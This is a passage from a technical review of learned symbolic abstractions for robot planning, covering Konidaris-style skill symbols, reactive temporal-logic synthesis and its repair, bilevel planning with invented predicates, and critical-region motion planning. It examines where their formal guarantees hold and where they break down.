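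Konidaris and colleagues regard these rules as simple over-generalisations. They argue that if the agent could reach such states, it would soon correct the rules. That seems right for an agent that can safely fail a few times in a video game. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to check a plan before the first run, because a new skill or a rearranged level could make those states reachable. The over-generalised rules also make the model harder to read, since a reader has to work out which of the 345 rules can ever apply.

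### What 42 nearly certain steps can add up to

Rounding 95% up to certainty introduces a small error in a single rule, but the errors multiply over a long plan. If each of 42 skills had a 95% chance of being able to start, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.95⁴² ≈ 0.116, or about 12%. After rounding, the probability calculated from the PPDDL would be 100%.

This is a worst-case calculation, not a result from the paper. Most skills in the game are probably much closer to 100%, and the rounding affects only whether a skill can start, so the 47% chance of missing the ledge stays in the model. Konidaris and colleagues report planning times for the game but no success rate, so readers can't tell how much the rounding lowered it. They warn that the probability of completing a plan "drops very quickly" with its length unless each skill is very reliable. If each step succeeds 99%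 of the time, a 42-step plan succeeds about 66% of the time. Reaching 90% overall requires about 99.75% per step.

A test with 100 samples can't measure differences that small. If each sample gives a yes or no, a rule with a true 92% chance passes the 95% cutoff about 9% of the time. The program tests hundreds of combinations, so a few such rules would probably pass, and a planner that seeks the most reliable route will choose them over rules correctly marked 94%.

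An agent that senses its state and replans after each skill can recover from many failures. The 12% figure applies to a fixed sequence, which is what a person approves when they check a plan in advance.

### A robot, a bottle and a light switch

The robot, Anathema Device, had wheels, two arms and a depth camera. Its room contained a cupboard, a cooler and one bottle, which the robot had to move from one container to the other. A switch controlled a light inside the cupboard, and when the light was on, its brightness kept the robot from detecting the bottle. The cupboard door blocked the switch when open, and the robot couldn't open either container while holding the bottle.

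Konidaris and colleagues programmed the skills and chose by hand which to run, so that the data would cover all of them evenly. The program learned from 167 skill executions. The researchers compressed the depth data from the cupboard and cooler into 15 numbers and added the robot's position and arm joint angles, which gave 30 numbers per state. Where something was hidden, the system filled in what the camera had last seen there. The program produced 12 operators from this data.

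The planner solved two tasks in 5 and 4 milliseconds, and the robot carried out both plans. To move the bottle into the cupboard, the robot first opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It drove to the cupboard, turned off the light and opened the door before going back for the bottle. The planner derived this order from the learned preconditions; nobody had programmed it.

Twelve operators are few enough to read in one sitting, and some of them are strange. The rule for driving to the cupboard has a second outcome with probability 0.0417, in which the light switch flips and the light goes off. This never happened. In one run, an error in compressing the depth image made it look as though the switch had moved. (The figure equals 1/24, which would fit one bad run among 24.)

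| Skill | Less likely outcome in the learned rule | Probability | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to cupboard | Light goes off | 4.2% | Compression error in one run |
| Open cooler | Cooler stays closed | 7.7% | Real: the lid bounced shut in one run of 13 |
| Turn switch off | Skill runs but the switch stays put | 9.1% | Compression error in one run |
| Close cupboard | Light comes on | 23.5% | Konidaris and colleagues give none |

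A reader would question the first row, since driving across a room doesn't flip switches. The second and third rows look equally plausible in the PPDDL, but one describes the world and the other reflects a fault in the data. In the last row, the door may knock the switch as it closes, or the robot's stored picture of the switch may be wrong because the open door hides it from the camera. Readers can use the model to find what needs checking, but they then have to go back to the recordings or watch the robot.

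The printed probabilities also look more exact than they are. The operator lists a failure probability of 0.0769, based on one failure in 13 runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 36%.

An outcome that the model wrongly gives a 4% chance can matter a great deal to a planner. Suppose someone removed the skill for turning off the light. According to the model, the robot could still turn it off by driving back and forth between the cooler and the cupboard, with a 1 in 24 chance on each round trip. After 100 round trips, the model's probability of success is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰⁰, or 98.6%. Model checking would confirm that this strategy eventually succeeds with probability 1, even though the light in the real room would stay on.

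Errors can also make the model too pessimistic. Multiplying the probabilities along the sequence that moved the bottle into the cupboard, with no retries, gives a little under a 50% chance of reaching the goal. Most of the uncertainty comes from turning the switch and closing the cupboard. Konidaris and colleagues attribute the switch's predicted failures to errors in learning and compression, not to the skill itself.

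A reader can't see any of this from the code alone, because the symbols are only numbered, as in the Playroom. Konidaris and colleagues had to turn each symbol into a picture. They drew 200 samples from its distribution, filled in plausible values for the variables it doesn't cover, rebuilt the depth image from the compressed numbers, and averaged the results. The pictures showed that symbol6 means "switch up" and symbol7 means "switch down".

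A reader can misname a symbol even when its picture is clear. One symbol looks like "the robot is holding the bottle", but its grounding is a distribution over arm joint angles, because the robot keeps its arm raised while it carries something. The state includes no reading from the fingers, so if the bottle slipped out on the way to the cupboard, the arm would still be raised and the symbol would still be true.

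Another rule allows the robot to pick up the bottle from the cupboard only if the bottle is *not in the cooler*. No symbol stands for "bottle in cupboard" because the data could be described without one. There was one bottle and three places it could be, so a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper had to be in the cupboard. The rule assumes the bottle is always in one of these places, so it fails if someone takes the bottle away. A careful reader could spot this assumption once the pictures had shown what the symbols mean.

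Monitoring has a similar weakness here. To decide which symbols are true, the robot picks, for each factor, the symbol whose distribution has the highest density at the current state. It always picks one, even if the state resembles nothing in the data, so it will label a half-open cupboard door as either open or closed.

### Symbols that carry over to new tasks

These symbols are all specific to one room. A symbol that stands for the region of the map in front of a door is useless when the door is somewhere else. *Learning to Plan with Portable Symbols* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2018) therefore defines symbols from the agent's point of view. A symbol such as "in front of a door" can then apply in any building.

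That viewpoint leaves out information the planner needs. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2020) describes a robot in a building with four corridors. The dead ends all look alike, but two corridors lead inward to a junction with a window and two to a junction with only walls. Driving inward from any given dead end always leads to the same junction, but the portable rules assign equal probability to the two kinds of junction.

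James and colleagues solve this by numbering the distinct places in the current building and attaching the number to the symbol, as in dead-end(3). The robot then learns which numbered place leads to which by counting transitions over a series of runs. They prove that portable preconditions and images, together with this division of the current task into numbered places, are enough to compute the probability that any plan can run. The proof takes the numbers and the links between them as given, so the guarantee of Theorem 3 holds only once the robot has learned them, which it has to do again in every building. The portable rules alone have no such guarantee, as the coin toss shows.

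A new level of the Treasure Game took about 1,600 samples to model at first, but only 900 after four levels and 700 after seven. A model counted as good enough once it assigned an average probability above 0.75 to a set of two-step plans known to be optimal. This test can detect a model that rejects good plans but not one that accepts bad ones, so a classifier that returned "can run" for every skill in every state would get a perfect score.

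James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022), in *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning*, group objects into types so that one rule covers every object of a type. In a world of three blocks, this reduced the number of rules from 30 to 6. Strictly, two objects should share a type only if swapping them leaves every rule's preconditions and effects unchanged, but the program compares only the effects. Two doors that open in the same way would therefore share a type even if only one needs a key, unless the agent relearns for each task which door is which. Types also depend on what the agent happened to see. In a crafting game, one type exists only because the agent never saw its members used as ingredients during 20 episodes.

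James and colleagues describe the model before this grouping as "sound and complete for planning", but their printed rules for the three blocks contain a counterexample. For each block, the state records what kind of thing is directly above and below it, but not *which* block. One rule for picking up block B requires an empty hand, B on top of some block and with nothing above B, and C on the table with something on it. Its effects are that B is in the hand and C is clear.

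This is correct if B sits directly on C. But in a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top, all the preconditions still hold, and the rule wrongly predicts that lifting B leaves C clear, although A is still on it. In the model, the shortest way to get hold of C is to pick up B, put it on the table and pick up C. A plan checker will accept those three steps, but the third will fail because the hand can't pick up a covered block. The six general rules have the same fault for any three blocks.

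## Learned symbols in temporal logic: strategies correct by construction, and their repair

Every plan so far has been a list of skills that ends at a goal, but some tasks never end and depend on what other people do. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that has to keep every water glass at a table filled. The system learns its symbols with Konidaris and colleagues' method, translates the learned preconditions and effects into temporal logic, and builds a controller that provably satisfies the formulas. If no such controller exists, the system suggests skills that would make the task possible. Pacheck, James and colleagues (2021) tried this on two robots in a longer paper with the same title.

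### Formulas about time

Linear temporal logic adds time to ordinary true-or-false logic. The sign □ means "at every step from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later step", and ○ means "at the next step". Here are three formulas, with readable names in place of numbered symbols:

- □ ¬(RedInRack ∧ GreenInRack): the red and green vials are never in the rack together.
- □ (open-door → ○ ¬DoorClosed): whenever the robot runs open-door, the door is open at the next step.
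- □◇ (SwitchOn → GreenAtF): again and again, there is a step at which the green block is at location F or the switch is off.

Pacheck and colleagues use the third pattern for tasks that respond to a person. One formula specifies an arrangement of the blocks for when the switch is on, and another specifies a different arrangement for when it is off. If somebody never stops flipping the switch, the robot can satisfy both formulas without ever finishing an arrangement, because each formula comes true whenever the switch is in the other position.

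The full specification has the form *assumptions → guarantees*. The guarantees are what the robot must achieve, and the assumptions describe its environment, which here includes the results of its own skills. Pacheck and colleagues use only a fragment of the logic, called GR(1), because building a controller from unrestricted formulas can take time doubly exponential in their length. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) report in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* that the time for GR(1) grows with the square of the number of abstract states. However, each extra symbol can double the number of states.

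*Reactive synthesis* treats the specification as a game between the robot and its environment. The robot picks a skill, and the environment determines which of the skill's possible outcomes occurs and whether the switch flips. For a single goal, the program works backwards from the goal states. It adds every state from which some skill leads into the set whatever the environment does, and repeats until the set stops growing. If the set contains every initial state, the task is *realizable*, and the program extracts a *strategy*, a finite table that gives the robot's next skill for each situation that can arise.

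### A skill with two outcomes

Pacheck and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a robot whose continuous state is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Skill a₁ has two possible outcomes. The first changes both numbers, and the second changes only x₁. Skill a₂ has one outcome, which changes both. This produces five symbols. A, B and C stand for the separate ranges of x₁ that result from a₁'s first outcome, a₁'s second outcome and a₂, respectively. P and Q stand for the ranges of x₂ that result from a₁'s first outcome and a₂, respectively. The robot can start a₂ whenever A or B holds, whatever x₂ is.

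```
□ ( a₁ → ( ○A ∧ ○P ∧ ○¬B ∧ ○¬C ∧ ○¬Q )
         ∨ ( ○B ∧ ○¬A ∧ ○¬C ∧ (P ↔ ○P) ∧ (Q ↔ ○Q) ) )

□ ( ¬(○A ∨ ○B) → ¬○a₂ )
```

The first formula is an assumption listing everything a₁ can do. Its last two terms are needed to keep P and Q at their old values, because in synthesis, unlike in PDDL, a symbol that no formula constrains can change freely. The second formula is a guarantee that the robot runs a₂ only when A or B holds.

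Suppose the goal is C and Q, and the robot begins where a₁ can start. From any state with A or B, a₂ reaches the goal. Both outcomes of a₁ lead to such a state, so the starting state is also in the winning set, and the strategy is to run a₁, then a₂.

Now suppose the goal is A. The opponent answers a₁ with the second outcome every time, and the program returns *unrealizable*. This means that the formulas allow some behaviour of the environment that defeats every strategy, though the robot may still be able to do the task. The encoding has no probabilities, so the verdict would be the same if a₁ reached A in 99 runs out of 100.

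Engineers can get around this with a *fairness assumption* such as □◇(a₁ → A), which rules out running a₁ forever without success. This works if the robot can run a₁ again straight after a failure. But if the robot has to go back to the start with a₂ first, a₁ isn't running at that step, so a₁ → A is true there. The opponent can then make a₁ fail every time without violating the assumption.

### Blocks, plates and vials

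Pacheck and colleagues ran three demonstrations. A two-armed Baxter robot stacked blocks and pushed plates, and a Kinova arm moved vials between racks.

| | What the symbols describe | Skills given | Recorded runs | Symbols | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Block positions, from printed tags seen by wrist cameras | 9 | 1,052 | 19 | 256 states, 1 s |
| Plates | Raw images from a fixed camera | 6 | 100 | 9 | 124 states, 1 s |
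| Vials | Vial positions, from motion capture | 48 | 860 | 18 | 232 states, 22 s |

During data collection, the robot picked at random among the skills that could run, which were determined by a separate program with access to the object positions. This program used printed tags even for the plates, where the symbols came only from images.

The Baxter robot then rearranged its blocks while a person worked the switch. One location was raised, so the green block sometimes landed next to it, and the learned formulas included both outcomes. The task was unrealizable until the researchers added the assumption that repeated attempts would eventually succeed. They show an example run but give no success rate.

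For the plates, the program reduced each image to five numbers and wrongly learned that two skills might leave every plate where it was. In the mobile robot's model, a similar compression error had become an outcome with a 4% probability. In the plates' model, the error became a move that the opponent could make every time, so the researchers had to add another fairness assumption to cancel it. An invented outcome is usually the safer kind of error, because it makes the program reject tasks that the robot can do.

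The vial formulas contain a different kind of mistake. One skill has 12 learned combinations of preconditions, and one of them has the red and yellow vials in the same hole. Nothing in the data had shown the classifier that this can't happen.

### Suggestions for missing skills

When a task is unrealizable, the synthesis program can return a *counter-strategy*, which shows how the environment wins. The first repair method searches this counter-strategy for dead ends, where the robot has no legal move left. It takes the preconditions of the skills that led there, pairs them with new combinations of known effects, and runs synthesis again with each candidate skill added.

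For example, the researchers banned the green block from location B, which it had to pass through on its way from C to F. The method tried 62 candidates in under three minutes and found six that made the task realizable. One moved the block directly from C to F, and the robot could do the task once it had that skill. Another would leave the block hanging in the air at C's height, with one horizontal coordinate from C and the other from F. The model allows this because each coordinate has its own symbols, which is also why the Treasure Game had rules for standing inside solid concrete.

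The second method adds a skill with no restrictions, then removes unwanted outcomes and relaxes preconditions during the game computation until the robot can win. It is much faster. On the vial task, which needed two new skills, it returned 25 suggestions in 381 seconds, while the first method had found 22 when the researchers stopped it after seven hours. But the second method's suggestions often include more skills than necessary and are harder to interpret.

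The repair method can also suggest changes that satisfy the specification in ways nobody wants. In one plate task, its only suggestion was to change the skill for setting the green plate so that the skill always does nothing. This violates the fairness assumption. Because the specification is an implication, it is true when its assumption is false, so the robot satisfies it without setting the plate. An earlier version of the method suggested "skills" that controlled the diners, such as one that made the person with the green plate leave so that the robot could move it. Pacheck and colleagues changed the algorithm to forbid this.

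Unrepaired strategies can have this fault too. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, built robot controllers from GR(1) formulas whose symbols were success and failure reports from the robot's software, not learned sets of states. They tried to fix the retry problem described above by adding a memory variable that records that a success is still due. Some of the resulting specifications were realizable, yet their strategies entered cycles from which the robot could never reach the goal. They therefore check each finished strategy for such cycles and build no controller if they find one. They also test beforehand whether the robot could force its environment to break an assumption. Anyone using learned symbols would need both checks, because learned effects are also assumptions.

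### What the proof covers

Researchers call these strategies *correct by construction*, which here means that they satisfy the guarantees in every infinite sequence of abstract states that satisfies the assumptions. The proof covers retries, the person at the switch changing their mind, and every combination of listed outcomes, however long the robot runs.

An outcome that never appeared in the data isn't on the list. The vial data average about 18 runs per skill. If a skill drops its vial 5% of the time, the chance that no drop appears in 18 runs is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. The program would then record the assumption that the vial always arrives. When the robot drops the vial, that assumption becomes false, but the specification remains true because it requires results only if the assumptions hold. The robot will have obeyed its safety rules until the drop, but the proof doesn't cover what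 it does afterwards.

Wrong preconditions have the same effect, since a skill started where it can't work will have an outcome the abstraction doesn't list. The groundings matter too. Pacheck and colleagues count a symbol as true anywhere within five standard deviations of the average recorded end state, but the skill may never have stopped near the edge of that wide margin. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *INPROVF* that synthesis gives correctness guarantees "assuming the abstraction matches the physical world".

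A robot can at least notice when an assumption breaks. Meng and Kress-Gazit's monitor checks the abstract states before and after each step against the assumptions, and adds any unforeseen change to the list of possible ones. In their demonstration, a Stretch robot was about to clear a block out of its way when someone moved a stone to where the block was meant to go. The monitor stopped the robot, and the system took 0.4 seconds to revise the assumptions, 16 seconds to suggest a skill for putting the block elsewhere, and 1.1 seconds to build a new strategy. *INPROVF* uses a language model to propose the new skills and still checks each proposal by synthesis.

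People defined the regions by hand in both systems, but the monitor would also work with learned symbols. It detects only the changes that the symbols record, and it reacts after they happen. That is soon enough to correct a misplaced stone, but a dropped vial may already have broken.

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) keeps the temporal formulas but does not prove that the robot's behavior will satisfy them. A learned policy proposes several short movements, and a second network predicts which propositions will hold after each movement, the next time any of them changes. A small automaton built from the formula scores each movement by how much closer its predicted result is to completing the task, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. The robot can therefore follow new instructions without retraining.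 However, the score is only a prediction, and it multiplies the propositions' probabilities as if they were independent. The method also doesn't check whether the robot can still finish the task after a bad outcome.

### Formulas that mark where an abstraction is sound

The learned rules in Pacheck and colleagues' framework come with no description of where they hold. In *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, Bonet, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2019) derive such a description for a different kind of learned abstraction, meant to solve a family of planning problems at once.

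Their simplest family contains every blocks problem, of any size, whose goal is to clear block A. The abstraction tracks only n, the number of blocks above A, and has one abstract action, which decreases n when n > 0. They call an abstract action sound if, in every reachable state where its preconditions hold, at least one real action has the matching effects.

They use the exact rules of the real actions to derive formulas stating what must be true for such an action to exist. Here, the formula requires that whenever a block is above A, some clear block above A can be moved off the tower. Every physical tower meets this condition, but the planning language also permits circular towers, which fail it because each block rests on the next and none is clear. Their Theorem 3 states that the abstraction is sound for every problem that matches its start and goal conditions and whose reachable states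 all satisfy the formulas.

The method also works on a learned abstraction for a robot that carries balls between rooms. The formulas follow from simple facts, for example that a ball in the gripper isn't also in a room, so the abstraction is sound for any number of balls and grippers. Bonet and colleagues left automatic checking of the formulas to later work. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (2022) gives a sufficient condition for soundness that can be verified in first-order logic.

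Robots with learned symbols could use conditions like these. Pacheck and colleagues, for example, would not have had to write by hand the rule that two vials never share a hole if it had been derived. But the derivation starts from an exact, deterministic description of what every real action does. For blocks in a planning language, someone wrote that description, and it is complete by definition. For a robot arm, the real actions are movements and contacts, and the learned rules are the only symbolic description of them. Formulas derived from those rules could show that a still coarser model agrees with the rules, but they could not show that the arm will actually deliver a vial.

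The learned symbols may also be unable to express the condition. In the three-block world of James and colleagues, the faulty rule for lifting B is correct only if B sits directly on C. The symbols can express this indirectly by requiring A to be on the table. This no longer works with four blocks in two towers of two. The state records that B sits on a block and that C has a block on it, but both are also true when B is on the other tower.

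## Predicates invented to speed up planning, with every plan tested in a simulator

When learned symbols can't express the conditions under which a rule works, a planner can still test each plan in a simulator before the robot moves. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, by Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, takes this approach. The symbols can be wrong about some states as long as they lead the search quickly to a plan that passes the test, so the program selects predicates by how much planning time they save.

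### A search inside a search

Engineers supply the controllers, such as Pick and Stack, and a few *goal predicates*, such as On(a, b). They also supply a deterministic *transition model* f, which takes the full continuous state x and an action a and returns the next state f(x, a). The program learns the other predicates and the operators from demonstrations.

Each operator names a controller but leaves its continuous settings open, such as where on the table to put a block. A *sampler*, a small neural network trained on the same demonstrations, proposes values for them. *Bilevel planning* then works as follows:

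1. A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, looks for a sequence of operators that reaches the goal. The program notes the abstract state it expects after each step.
2. The sampler proposes settings for the first operator, and the transition model computes the resulting continuous state.
3. The program works out which predicates hold in that state. If they match the expected abstract state, it moves on to the next operator. If they don't, it draws new settings, usually up to ten times, and then goes back to redo the previous step.
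4. If it runs out of options at the first step, A* supplies another abstract plan. The planner returns the first sequence that passes every comparison and reaches the goal.

Suppose the door robot chooses a reaching distance from 0 to 5 cm this way, and the sampler first proposes 4.5 cm. AtHandle holds in the simulator, so the program moves on, but the simulated pull leaves the door closed. The program goes back, draws 2 cm, and both comparisons succeed. If the sampler draws distances uniformly, the chance that all ten of ten draws exceed the 4 cm limit is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

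Sometimes the planner has to change the abstract plan itself. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that presses buttons with its gripper or with a stick, but has no predicate for which buttons it can reach. The planner first proposes pressing both buttons directly. When that fails, it tries other abstract plans until it finds one that uses the stick. The first grasp it samples leads to a collision, and the next one works. Gripping the stick lower lets the robot reach farther, but the stick's holder may block that grip. The abstract state is the same whether the robot grips the stick high or low.

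The time needed to reject a bad abstract plan may grow exponentially with the plan's length, according to *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025). With ten samples per step, a ten-step plan allows ten billion combinations. The bilevel planner in that study therefore uses some failures to guide its search. If an object got in the way, it adds a precondition that the robot must move the object first. The planner of Silver, Chitnis and colleagues instead moves on to the next abstract plan and never returns to the failed one, so it can miss a solution that different samples would have found.

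### Choosing predicates by the time they save

The program builds candidate predicates from a small grammar. The simplest compare one feature of one object with a constant, as in "the block's height is at most 0.875". The grammar also has negation and "for all", so it can turn On(x, y) into "no block is on y". The program lists 200 candidates, simplest first, and chooses among them by *hill climbing*. It starts with only the goal predicates and repeatedly adds the candidate that most reduces the estimated planning time, until no candidate helps.

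In one block-stacking task, the goal predicates alone allow a plan that stacks two blocks without picking either up. The program adds a predicate that means roughly Holding, and the plans now include picking up, but they call for lifting a block that has another on top of it. After the program adds NothingAbove, the next plan clears the top block but then picks up a second block while still holding the first. Planning succeeds once the program adds HandEmpty.

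Measuring the real planning time for each candidate set would mean training new samplers every time. The program instead runs only the abstract search and guesses whether each abstract plan can be refined. The guess depends on the plan's number of steps n and the number n* in the demonstration for the same task:

P(refinable) ≈ (1 − ε) ε^|n − n*|, with ε = 10⁻⁵

The demonstrations are nearly optimal, so if a much shorter plan worked, the demonstrator would probably have used it. In the stacking task, a working plan takes six actions, so the two-step plan's estimated probability of working is about 10⁻²⁰. The estimated time combines these probabilities with the number of abstract states that A* generates and a fixed value of 1,000 for each refinement attempt.

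The formula does not depend on what the steps are, so an abstract plan of the right length counts as almost certain to work even if every step is wrong. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues call their scheme "surprisingly minimal".

Earlier researchers mostly chose symbols to make predictions accurate. The strictest standard is *bisimulation*, under which two continuous states may share an abstract state only if every action takes them to states that again share one. A model that meets this standard predicts each next abstract state exactly. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues tested an approximate version, which picks predicates to minimise the number of demonstrated actions whose results the model gets wrong.

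It consistently picked good predicates but stopped too early. With blocks, the goal predicates and Holding already satisfy the standard on the demonstrations. A competent demonstrator never tries to lift a covered block, so no demonstration contradicts a rule that allows it. The planning-time estimate does penalise such a rule, because the rule leads to suspiciously short plans.

### Four simulated tasks

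Silver, Chitnis and colleagues compared the methods in four simulated environments. In PickPlace1D, a robot covers targets with blocks along a line. In Blocks, it builds towers. In Painting, it washes, dries and paints objects and puts them in a box or on a shelf. In Tools, it fastens screws, nails and bolts. The robot learned from between 50 and 200 demonstrations, and most test tasks involved more objects than the training tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved within ten seconds, averaged over ten runs of 50 tasks each.

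| Method | PickPlace1D | Blocks | Painting | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates chosen for planning time | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Same, but only the first abstract plan tried | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 42.8 |
| Predicates written by hand | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Goal predicates only | 39.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Baselines* | | | | |
| Predicates chosen for accuracy (bisimulation) | 98.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
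| Predicates chosen so that few operators apply | 98.4 | 98.4 | 20.2 | 75.8 |
| Predicates that make the demonstrations look most rational | 98.4 | 64.8 | 88.6 | 64.2 |
| Neural policy, with attempts tested in the simulator | 100.0 | 27.8 | 59.2 | 25.6 |
| Neural policy alone | 15.2 | 35.4 | 0.6 | 22.0 |
| Random actions | 19.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In three environments, the planner could nearly always refine its first abstract plan. In Tools it often couldn't, because a screwdriver has to match the shape of the screw and the grammar can't compare the features of two objects. Some screws fit no screwdriver at all, and the robot has to fasten them by hand. The planner solved 96.8% of these tasks by trying up to 1,000 abstract plans, and 42.8% when it had to stop after one. (In Tools it drew only one sample per step, so some first plans may have failed because of a badly placed object, not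 a badly chosen tool.)

These percentages measure how often the planner finds a plan in time. They can't show how often an accepted plan fails, because the planner and the test use the same transition model, so any plan the planner accepts also passes the test. Learning the predicates also took a lot of computing. In Tools, learning lasted about five hours on average, compared with under three minutes when a person supplied the predicates. The method still relied on human work, since the demonstrations came from a planner that used the handwritten predicates.

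### An operator that only has to be right once

Write F(s, ω) for the abstract state that operator ω predicts from s, with α(x) again the abstract state of x. An operator meets the weak standard of Silver, Chitnis and colleagues if, for *some* continuous state x and *some* setting that the sampler can propose for the action a,

F(α(x), ω) = α(f(x, a))

An operator that works from one state in a million meets this requirement. Two operators can both meet it even if the first never ends in a state from which the second works, so a plan that chains them may be impossible to refine. It is also hard to prove an operator faulty. One failed run would be enough if the operator had to work from every state, but it only has to work from one, and however many runs fail, that state may not have been tried yet.

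The paper proves a property it calls soundness over the data. The program groups demonstrated actions that used the same controller and had the same effects, then makes one operator from each group. The operator's preconditions are whatever was true before every action in the group. So for each demonstrated action, at least one operator predicts the result correctly. This is much weaker than the soundness needed to check a plan. A second operator for the same controller may apply in the same state and predict a different result, and the proof covers only states in the demonstrations.

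Because the operators guarantee so little, confidence in a plan depends on the accuracy of the simulator that tests it. Suppose the door robot's real limit is 4 cm, but the simulator sets it at 4.5 cm. The planner then accepts target distances spread evenly from 0 to 4.5 cm, and the real door opens 4/4.5 = 89% of the time.

Even with the right limit, a simulator without randomness can pass plans that often fail on the real robot. The search returns the first settings that pass, even if they lie at the edge of the working range. If the real gripper stops up to 1 cm from its target in either direction, with every error equally likely, a target of 3.9 cm passes the simulation but fails almost half the time in practice. Averaged over all the targets the planner might accept, one run in 16 fails. Engineers could learn the transition model from data instead of writing it, but the test would then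 include the learned model's errors.

### What an auditor can still use

An untested abstract plan is of little use to an auditor, as the 42.8% in Tools shows. One that has passed the simulator test is more useful because it accurately summarizes the simulation at the end of every skill, when the simulated robot was in exactly the abstract state that the plan lists. Model checking is also still of some use, because the planner returns only plans that follow the abstract model. If no path through the model ever puts the red block on the shelf, no returned plan will leave it there at the end of a skill in the simulator.

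But the comparison covers only the predicates, which the program chose to speed up planning. The program also adds a small penalty for complexity, mainly to exclude predicates that make no difference to planning time. It would probably exclude a predicate such as "the cup is upright", so the arm could knock over a cup while carrying a block and every comparison would still succeed. To check that cups stay upright, an auditor would do better to ignore the learned predicates and test the continuous states that the simulator produces, including those in the middle of a skill if the simulator can supply them.

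Reading the operators can mislead too, because some preconditions describe good strategy rather than physics. In PickPlace1D, the learned rule lets the robot pick up a block only if it isn't on a target. The robot could physically lift a block off a target, but a block that already covers its target should stay there. The predicate in this rule and another like it made planning about 7.5 times faster than the handwritten predicates did. But if a block started on the wrong target, the model would contain no way to move it.

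Other preconditions are accidents of the demonstrations. In the operators printed for Tools, the robot may pick up a bolt only when every nail is on every contraption. This condition is trivially true in a task without nails. In a task with one nail and two contraptions, the rule would never apply, because the nail can't be on both contraptions at once.

Some of the groundings are also surprising. In the example printed for Blocks, the predicate that looks like Holding is true when a block's height exceeds 0.875. Each block's state includes a bit recording whether the robot has grasped it, but the program didn't use that bit. Presumably only held blocks got that high in the demonstrations. A block at the top of a tall enough tower would also count as held.

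The invented predicates also depend on the planner. When Silver, Chitnis and colleagues changed the heuristic that guides A*, the program invented a predicate meaning "not on any block". With that heuristic, an off-the-shelf planner solved a 36-block problem in 12.5 seconds using the new predicates, but found no plan in two hours using the standard description. Two robots with the same experience but different search software could therefore invent different predicates for an auditor to read.

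### Regions that every route passes through

Shah and Srivastava (2022), in *Using Deep Learning to Bootstrap Abstractions for Hierarchical Robot Planning*, prove a stronger result about their abstract plans, for the narrower problem of moving a robot without collisions. Their continuous state is the robot's *configuration*, meaning its position and joint angles. Ordinary motion planners pick configurations at random and connect them, and they have trouble finding paths through doorways because few random configurations place the robot in one.

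The construction starts from *critical regions*, which *Autonomously Learning World Model Representations For Efficient Robot Planning* (Shah, 2024) describes as hubs, such as the centre of a room, and bottlenecks, such as a doorway. A region's criticality is the fraction of observed motion plans that pass through it, divided by its share of the space. If 40% of plans go through a doorway that takes up 0.1% of the space, the doorway's criticality is 400. A patch of open floor with 10% of the plans and 5% of the space has a criticality of 2.

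To learn where these regions are, Shah and Srivastava sampled 100 goals in each of 20 training environments and 50 starting points for each goal, for a total of 100,000 motion-planning problems. They trained a neural network on the solutions so that it could predict the critical regions of a new floor plan. They then assigned every configuration to its nearest critical region, dividing the space into cells. Each cell is an abstract state, and moving from one cell to another is an abstract action.

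The theorem has two conditions. Every cell must be *strongly connected*, meaning a collision-free path inside the cell joins any two of its configurations. Each cell in the abstract plan must also be a neighbour of the next, so that some collision-free path leads from one into the other without entering a third. If both hold, a *holonomic* robot, which can control each direction of movement independently, has a collision-free path from start to goal that stays inside the plan's cells.

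Because each cell is connected, the robot can move from anywhere in the first cell to the point where it crosses into the second. It can then reach the next crossing in the same way, and so on to the goal. This proves that every abstract plan through neighbouring cells can be refined, as the downward refinement property requires. The proof doesn't hold for a car because a car can't move sideways, so a path on the floor plan may have a corner too tight for it.

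The theorem holds for any set of regions as long as the cells meet its conditions, so errors by the neural network don't affect it. Badly placed regions only slow the search. But the planner doesn't check the conditions. Shah and Srivastava write that building the full diagram of cells is practically infeasible, so the planner only looks up the nearest critical region when it needs one. The planner also has no information about which abstract actions the robot can carry out.

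When a thin wall separates two rooms, the critical region nearest to a corner of one room may be a metre away in the other, while the doorway of the corner's own room is three metres away. The formal definition would make the corner a separate cell, because cells must be connected. But the lookup uses straight-line distance, so it puts the corner in the same abstract state as the room behind the wall. The theorem doesn't cover plans that use such a state.

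As in bilevel planning, the assurance in practice comes from a test at the lower level. The program proposes several abstract plans and passes them all to a motion planner, which returns only paths without collisions in its model of the room. The motion planner also keeps taking some samples from the whole space, so bad abstract plans can't permanently prevent it from finding a solution. Shah and Srivastava use this to argue that their method is *probabilistically complete* for every type of robot, provided the motion planner is. This means that if a path exists, the chance of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues.

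The experiments covered 20 settings with four robots: a rectangle, a car, a hinged robot and an arm with eight degrees of freedom. In environments not used for training, the method was nearly ten times faster than the best existing planners. In three of the environments, planners that sample the space evenly solved no problems within 600 seconds. The method also worked well for the car, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In early experiments, the abstractions didn't help an ordinary search from start to goal, because of collisions with obstacles. The abstractions became useful when the search started from many regions at once.

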